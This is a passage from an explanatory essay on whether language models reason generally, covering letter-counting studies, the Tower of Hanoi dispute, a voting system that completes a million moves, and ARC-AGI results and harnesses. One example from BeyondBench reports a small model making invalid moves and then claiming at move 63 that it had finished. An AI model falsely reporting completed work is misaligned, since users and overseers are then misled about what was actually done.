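They then tested whether such states affect the answer. They gave the model a row of 10 letters and replaced some of its internal states with states from rows of 1 to 26 letters. Replacing the states at the letters themselves changed the answer, most strongly around layer 31 of 62. Replacing just the state at the end of the prompt didn't change the answer until around layer 51. So the model seems to build up a count across the letters in its middle layers, then pass the result to the end of the prompt, where it produces the answer.

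This is good evidence that the model keeps a running count. It is weaker evidence that the model has a fixed number of states, because a signal that became too faint to read would cause the same sudden failure.

### What a larger study changed

Later in 2026 the same researchers published a heavily revised version, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), with more models and a stricter test. They asked 205 models to count the letters in rows of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and accepted only exact answers. They defined a model's counting capacity as the row length at which its answers go from mostly right to mostly wrong. The median capacity was 50 letters and the highest was 627.

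| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 158 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |

Newer models often count further, but the changes that made them better at other things haven't reliably made them better at counting. GPT-4 managed 46, GPT-5 managed 101 and GPT-5.4 managed 208. The median was 35 for models released in 2023 and 56 for those released in 2026, although there were only four models from 2023. But Claude Opus 5 counts less than a third as far as the much older Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5.6 Sol does worse than GPT-5.4. Two tests of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, which is too little to explain these gaps.

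The new study also weakens the comparison with fingers. In six models with public weights, the early layers still carried a signal of the count after the answers had gone wrong. The signal rose more slowly than before, and the later layers no longer turned it into an exact answer. In another experiment, Dai and Fan replaced a model's internal states for the last eight to twelve letters with states from a different row. In 10 of 13 cases, the open model gpt-oss-20b then continued counting from the other row's total and gave exactly the answer this implied. Two other models did this less often. A rule for adding one would also continue from whatever total it was given, at least within the range where it works.

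Some of the mistakes also look like slips in a procedure. Gemini 3.7 Flash has a capacity of about 350, and in one test 32 of its 47 mistakes beyond that point were exactly 100 too low. When Dai and Fan asked it for only the last digit of the count, on rows of up to 479 letters, it was right 233 times out of 240. Guessing would be right about one time in ten. Perhaps the model counts in groups and then miscounts the groups. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the slip might happen there.

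Other results are still evidence against models using a general rule to count. Claude Sonnet 5 could count to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only to 19 when section signs (§) did, whereas someone who knows how to count letters can ignore the punctuation.

Dai and Fan had also claimed in May that counting and problem-solving compete for the same limited resource, because GPT-5.4 mini counted worse while answering reasoning or coding questions. The revised study tested two other models with several additional tasks and a control for prompt length. For each model, only one task seemed to reduce counting capacity more than the control did, and for one model that difference could have been due to chance.

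### Why notes help with some procedures and not with counting

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens when it reasoned. This is surprising because writing down intermediate results is how a small rule handles a long input.

Their explanation is that a note is useful only if the model can match it to a place in the input. A model can write "50 so far", but it can't find the fiftieth letter again, because all the letters look the same. A person could tick each letter with a pencil, but the model can't mark its prompt. It can copy out the letters with a number beside each one, but then it has to know when to stop copying, which requires the count it was trying to find. In some of the written reasoning Dai and Fan examined, models kept numbering past the end of the row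 or stopped at a round number. One reached 1,000 before writing that it still had to count the original row.

If this explanation is right, models should do better when every step has its own landmark. Dai and Fan tested this with three models and three kinds of procedure:

- **Running totals.** The model starts with a number and applies a list of additions and subtractions to it in order.
- **Chains of words.** Each word points to another word, in a shuffled list, and the model has to follow the chain to the end.
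- **A four-state machine.** The model gets a table of rules and a series of inputs, and has to work out the machine's final state.

In seven of the nine tests, the models were still mostly right at 320 steps, the longest length tried. Claude Sonnet 5, which counts to about 90, was right on nearly all running totals of up to 320 steps and could follow chains of about 300 words. The first paper's claim that all models were incapable of stably executing simple learned rules was too strong.

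Reasoning also helped models follow objects that swapped places. Among 13 models tested with reasoning on and off, it increased the number of swaps they could follow by a median factor of 4.6, but it barely changed how far they could count. More room for notes therefore delays failure at following swaps, as it should if the models have a rule, but not at counting identical letters.

People might also fail this test, since anyone counting a row of 600 identical letters by eye, without pointing or making marks, would probably lose their place. A person could admit to losing count, while the models gave a wrong number, but the models had been told to reply with only a number. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether models understand counting. It does show that they can't be trusted to count a long row by reading it.

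It is less clear whether this matters for other work. Dai and Fan found that models that count further also tend to complete longer tasks, even after accounting for the models' general ability. The task lengths come from METR, an organization that measures how long the same tasks take skilled people. But Dai and Fan found the relationship by searching through 66 benchmarks, and it rests on only 24 models. Adding the counting results didn't clearly improve predictions of how long a task a model could complete. They say they haven't shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

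### Lengths beyond the training data

These experiments don't directly measure length generalization, because nobody outside the companies knows how long the rows in a commercial model's training data were. A model with a capacity of 89 may have trained on longer rows or only on shorter ones. Experiments with small networks avoid this problem because the researchers choose the training data. As Dai and Fan report, Yingshan Chang and Yonatan Bisk found in 2024 that transformers need built-in assumptions about position to count beyond the lengths they trained on.

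Position matters in arithmetic too. A network trained only on numbers of up to 20 digits may add any pair of digits correctly, but it has never had to find the twenty-first column. Writing out the steps will help only if each step also shows which digits come next.

The running totals are easier in this respect because each change to the total is on its own line, and a model can copy that line into its notes before applying the change. Success over 320 lines is good evidence that the model is repeating a step, but it doesn't show that the model could add two 320-digit numbers.

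### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

There is a simple rule for any number of disks. To move *n* disks, move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. The chance of completing them all falls quickly, even for someone who rarely makes a mistake:

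| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes at 1 per 1,000 moves | Chance at 1 per 10,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically zero | 4% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, but models began to fail at around eight, and with more disks their accuracy fell to near zero. Models that reasoned before answering stayed accurate on harder puzzles than models that didn't, but they also failed eventually. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles got harder, then shorter ones as they approached the difficulty at which their accuracy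 collapsed. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

The table shows that a steep fall in accuracy doesn't by itself support this conclusion. A system that knows the rule but occasionally slips would also go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong over a few extra disks. If it made a tenth as many mistakes, it could handle only about three more disks.

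But random slips don't explain all the errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, yet with 12 disks it went wrong before the fiftieth move. A constant rate of mistakes wouldn't make the first one come earlier in the longer puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models the solution method, which hardly helped. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the method rather than discovering it.

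Critics objected that the test partly measured how much a model can write. The limit was 64,000 tokens, and if each move takes about ten tokens, listing the moves for 13 disks takes more than 80,000. This is a good objection to the results for the largest towers, but it doesn't explain failures at eight disks, which need only 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues also say the models mostly stopped well before the limit.

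Another objection was that a puzzle about pairs of people crossing a river can't be solved with six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, so failing those versions doesn't show a weakness in the model. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in only 11 moves.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows easily from a known rule, whereas other puzzles require a search through many possible moves. That could explain why a model makes 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only four in a river-crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest instead that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few of them in training. If so, the models may have succeeded on the Tower of Hanoi in large part because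 it is a famous puzzle that they had seen often.

Smaller models also have trouble tracking the disks. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a model with 4 billion weights attempted the puzzle with seven disks, which takes 127 moves. It went wrong at move 23 by putting disk 5 on the smaller disk 3. It then made more invalid moves and reported at move 63 that it had finished.

### A million moves without a mistake

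Five months after the Apple paper, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, but they never asked it for the whole solution. Their system works like this:

1. Software gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
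2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. The software discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies are wrong more often.
4. It asks again until one answer is three votes ahead of every other answer.
5. It passes the winning position to a new call, which knows nothing about the earlier moves except the last one.

If a model gives the right answer with probability *p*, and all its mistakes agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

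1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

GPT-4.1 mini made about one mistake per 1,000 short replies. If a move needs a lead of three votes to be chosen, the chance of choosing a wrong one is about one in a billion, and the chance of any wrong move in the whole solution is about 0.1%. Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong choice about 1,000 times rarer, so a task 1,000 times as long would need a lead of only four votes to keep the same overall risk.

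The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which was nearly true. When Meyerson and colleagues tested 10,000 steps twice, the model got no step wrong both times. In the full run, a few steps were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting, but all 1,048,575 moves were correct.

The most important result for the counting argument is that the models' error rates per move stayed roughly the same as the number of disks increased. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, so twenty disks can be in about 3.5 billion legal positions, and GPT-4.1 mini is very unlikely to have stored a move for each of them. It was applying a rule to positions it had almost certainly never seen. The earlier collapse was therefore not caused by a limit on which positions a language model can handle.

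However, Meyerson and colleagues supplied the system's strategy and decided how to divide the task, and ordinary software kept the records and counted the votes. Voting also doesn't help when a model's most common answer is wrong. If a model usually counts 300 letters in a row of 400, asking it more times makes 300 more likely to win. Software could split the row into groups of 20 for the model to count and add up, but then the software would be doing the part that is hard for the model.

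### What changes when a model can write code

A model that can write and run a program doesn't have to carry out every step itself. The rule for the Tower of Hanoi takes only a few lines of code, which work for any number of disks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* reports a preliminary test in which several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, wrote a program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks. It describes their accuracy as very high, without giving an exact score, and says they used fewer than 5,000 tokens, far fewer than they would have needed to write out all 32,767 moves.

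These models could state a rule that solves a tower of any height, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't follow it reliably for tall ones. The test doesn't show that they could have worked out the rule themselves, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks. An unpublished puzzle would test that better.

Running code also doesn't help if the program gets the wrong data. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row of letters into a tool, without counting them. Claude Sonnet 5 copied rows exactly up to 448 letters and Gemini 3.7 Flash up to 420. On longer rows, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated parts and Gemini 3.7 Flash left parts out. A program that counted the letters in such a copy would give the wrong answer. If the program reads the original text directly, a single line of code can count a row of any length that fits in the computer's memory.

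## How larger and newer systems do on unfamiliar problems

A test of general reasoning should use problems that don't appear in a model's training data, as the Tower of Hanoi does. Such problems are hard to find because developers train models on much of what people have published. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, began the best-known attempt to write them.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

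In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy it. They can build in knowledge of the task, or they can give the system more practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some details, his formula gives a system credit for each task in proportion to

difficulty of generalizing / (built-in knowledge + experience)

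and then averages over many tasks. The difficulty is high when the system has to handle situations very unlike the ones it learned from. A lookup table, which can't generalize, gets no credit. If two programs with the same built-in knowledge become equally good at a new game, one after 10 hours of play and the other after 25,000, Chollet counts the first as far more intelligent.

A developer who adds skills one task at a time is like someone counting to infinity, because there is always another task. But a finite system can learn very efficiently, because efficiency isn't measured by the number of tasks learned. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs Chollet's tests, takes people as its standard. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which it published in September 2026, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

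### An ARC puzzle

Chollet published his first test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

One of the public puzzles turns a grid of three by three cells into one of nine by nine. With X for a coloured cell and a dot for a black one, its rule works like this:

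```
Input      Output

X X .      X X .   X X .   . . .
. . X      . . X   . . X   . . .
. X .      . X .   . X .   . . .

. . .   . . .   X X .
           . . .   . . .   . . X
           . . .   . . .   . X .

           . . .   X X .   . . .
           . . .   . . X   . . .
           . . .   . X .   . . .
```

In one puzzle, the output contains a copy of the whole input wherever the input has a coloured cell. There are 512 ways to fill a three-by-three grid with one colour and black. Someone who sees the rule from three examples can solve the other 509, which a lookup table made from those examples could not do. The puzzle needs no specialist knowledge. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice at one gives little direct help with the next.

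### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on the first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, stayed below 20% until 2024, although language models had grown enormously by then. The top score in the 2024 competition was 55.5%. ARC Prize (2025) says the test also identified the arrival of reasoning models that year. So the breakthrough came with new methods, after years in which larger models had made little difference.

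ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. ARC Prize introduced it with the words "Scale is not enough" and described it as resistant to brute force. In the 2025 competition, where programs had to run on limited hardware, the best program scored 24.03%. Companies' models could use more computation. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and a system that Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54% at $30 per puzzle. Poetiq's system used a method called refinement, proposing a solution, checking it against the examples and revising it.

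Seven months later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores are too high to dismiss, but developers had known the format for years and could have produced as many similar puzzles for training as they wanted. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the next test, acknowledges that even carefully made sets of fixed puzzles can lose their value once developers target them with training data.

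### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games.

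The score depends on how many actions a model needs. At launch, ARC Prize took the action count of the second-best of ten first-time players, divided it by the model's count, and squared the result. If the person needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Beating the person earns nothing extra. ARC Prize also planned to stop models at five times the human count, and a model that finishes just within that limit gets 4%. A model that scores below 1% is therefore finishing hardly any levels, or only the early ones, which count for less.

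| Date | Best model so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The first figure is from the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*; the original version ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with 0.37%. The last is from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that the foundation released on 4 December. All five figures come from tests on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, run with its own minimal testing software.

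Such software is called a harness. It shows the model the game, passes on the model's actions and determines what the model can remember. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the older parts of the game's record when it gets too long (called compaction). With this harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% instead of 62.7%, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

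ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies because it gives every model the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different harnesses. The gap between harnesses persists in later models. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% and 49.8%.

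ARC Prize also compared GPT-6 Astra with the median person who completed each level. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has understood a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected that models would still need far more actions than people, even in games they could solve.

This is still incomplete evidence of intelligence by Chollet's definition. The score covers only experience inside the game, but his formula also includes what the system knew beforehand, and Astra learned from far more text than anyone could read. People bring a lifetime of experience too, and nobody has a good way to compare that with Astra's training.

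### Does more thinking help?

Astra has a setting for how much it reasons, so ARC Prize's results can be used to compare runs with the same model weights that differ only in test-time compute and harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
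| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, more reasoning usually helps, although a little reasoning gives worse results than none. With the adapter, reasoning makes almost no difference, partly because there is little room for improvement. Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than it does in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

At the "none" setting there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the adapter's advantage there probably comes from keeping a better record of the game. This fits the theory of what a chain of thought can do. A procedure can build only on results it still has, so a model that loses track of what it has tried must work it out again. The adapter runs got better results with less calculation because they repeated less work. On the combinations of game and effort that both harnesses solved, they used 49% fewer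 tokens.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions. With preserved reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Sol's overall score with these settings as 38.3% and compares it with the official 7.8%. That would be nearly a fivefold gain, but OpenAI claims a threefold one. OpenAI probably used the public games, on which Sol had officially scored 13.3%, which would explain the threefold figure. If so, its 38.3% isn't comparable with the 30.2% that Opus 5 scored on unpublished games.

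Chollet accepts general settings of this kind if they are available to all customers and not built for ARC-AGI-3. He rejects harnesses that contain knowledge about the test. Such a harness can itself contain the solution. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had written for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

Other harnesses are harder to classify. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against what had happened so far, and plan with it. They report 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing the models' weights. ARC Prize hasn't verified these scores. They come from the public games, and the researchers reran the worst ones with a stronger model or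 setting and kept the better result. Even so, Sol's rise from 13% to 95% is probably too large for reruns alone to explain. Sol seems to have had much of the ability these games need but no way to use it without the harness.

### Did the models get bigger, or better trained?

Changes to the harness can't explain all of the gains, because scores also rose when it stayed much the same. Sol scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, both without preserved reasoning, so something about the model must have improved.

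Larger models are one possible cause, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining (the initial training on text), reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed. GPT-5 is one clear case of progress without more training compute. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that it took less calculation to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning, which was cheaper with a smaller model.

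Small systems have also done well on the ARC tests. The first prize for progress on ARC-AGI-3 went to a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code, according to ARC Prize (2026). In the 2026 competition, Yi-Chia Chen's program scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The program used open-source AI without internet access, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Faisal mentions a model with 76 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Chinchilla, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

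A system can get a modest score without a neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes AlexNot, which searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples, a little like a bounded version of Solomonoff's predictor. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each.

These results show that a system doesn't have to be large to score well on ARC. They don't show that a small system can reason generally, because the builders designed these systems for this kind of puzzle. AlexNot's search, for example, relies on built-in ideas about objects and patterns, which would lower its rating under Chollet's formula.

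Reinforcement learning raises a similar doubt about the large models. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that the company could have rewarded the model for exploring similar games and discovering their rules, although nobody has shown that it did. ARC Prize credits the model's better logical reasoning.

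Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, give some evidence for The Decoder's suggestion. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, and it is hard to explain if Opus 5 had simply become better at learning rules.

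### Is there a common factor?

If models were becoming more capable in general, a model that did well on one test should tend to do well on others. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) and found that a single factor accounted for much of the variation in models' scores. A second factor distinguished models that were strong at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models at the time.

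Later scores seem to follow a similar pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% in programming, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It also scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1 at controlling a simulated robot. But the companies' ranking depends on the test. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra in programming, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads both in business tasks.

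Test scores can share a common factor even if every skill is separate. Pinker's comparison with an overall rating for cars applies here, since a carmaker can improve the engine, the brakes and the seats in the same year. Developers similarly add training in programming, mathematics and office work to each new model, which would raise the scores together. Some skills have not improved with the rest. For example, several newer models are worse than older ones at counting identical letters.

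### Mathematics and open-ended research

The strongest evidence that these systems don't just retrieve stored answers comes from mathematics, because a new proof can't have been stored in advance. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about networks. The conjecture is that in any network where removing any one link never cuts off one part from another, you can choose a set of closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers.

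Faisal reports that ARC Prize also points to an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The Riemann hypothesis has a long history of failed proofs, so that claim needs especially careful checking. But one correct proof of an open conjecture is enough to make the case against lookup tables, so the case doesn't depend on this one.

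Sol's mathematical success came in the same month as its official score of 7.8% on games that untrained people can solve. The harness explains part of the gap. The subject may explain some of the rest, because many mathematical answers can be checked, which suits reinforcement learning.

Open-ended research is harder to reward. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and Opus 4.8 is no longer among the best models.

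More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's report on a trial in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on biology problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But the model still overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work and cited research that was only superficially relevant. Anthropic judged it highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging novelty.

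### General ability or a growing set of skills?

Two explanations fit most of these results. Training may be improving models' general ability to learn new things, whatever the subject. Or it may be adding separate skills one at a time, including the skill of solving each new test once developers know its format.

If the ability to reason is general, newer models should beat older ones on a new kind of test before anyone has trained for it. If developers are instead adding separate skills, all models should start badly, and scores should rise only after the test's format becomes known.

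The first results on ARC-AGI-3 fit the second explanation. Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and that its successor scored 7.8% three months later, even though the successor already scored above 90% on both earlier ARC tests. Success on the fixed puzzles in those tests had carried over only weakly to the games in ARC-AGI-3. But the official harness discarded the models' reasoning after each action, so the low scores partly reflected a lack of memory.

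A robot test from November 2026 is more favourable to general ability. The company Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid, with five practice runs at each of ten tasks before they were tested on altered scenes (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0, compared with 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, compared with 29.1 for Fable 5.1. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), eight days before Artificial Analysis released the test, so OpenAI probably hadn't trained the model for those exact tasks. It may well have trained the model to control other robots.

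The gains were uneven. All nine models earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, mainly because they were bad at grasping. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing bottles upright from 5 attempts in 10 to 10 in 10, with no change to the model.

The two explanations also overlap more than they seem to. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to find its way, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. Even if this is a trained skill, it is a skill at learning how unfamiliar things work, which is what Chollet wanted to measure. The important question is how far that skill extends. ARC Prize says its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world,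 and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones. The most informative scores will come from models finished before their developers knew the format, and tested with general software that lets the models keep their reasoning. If those models start near zero, as their predecessors did in March 2026, and scores then climb within months, that will favour the explanation that AI systems have a growing set of skills. A high initial score would be much harder to explain that way.
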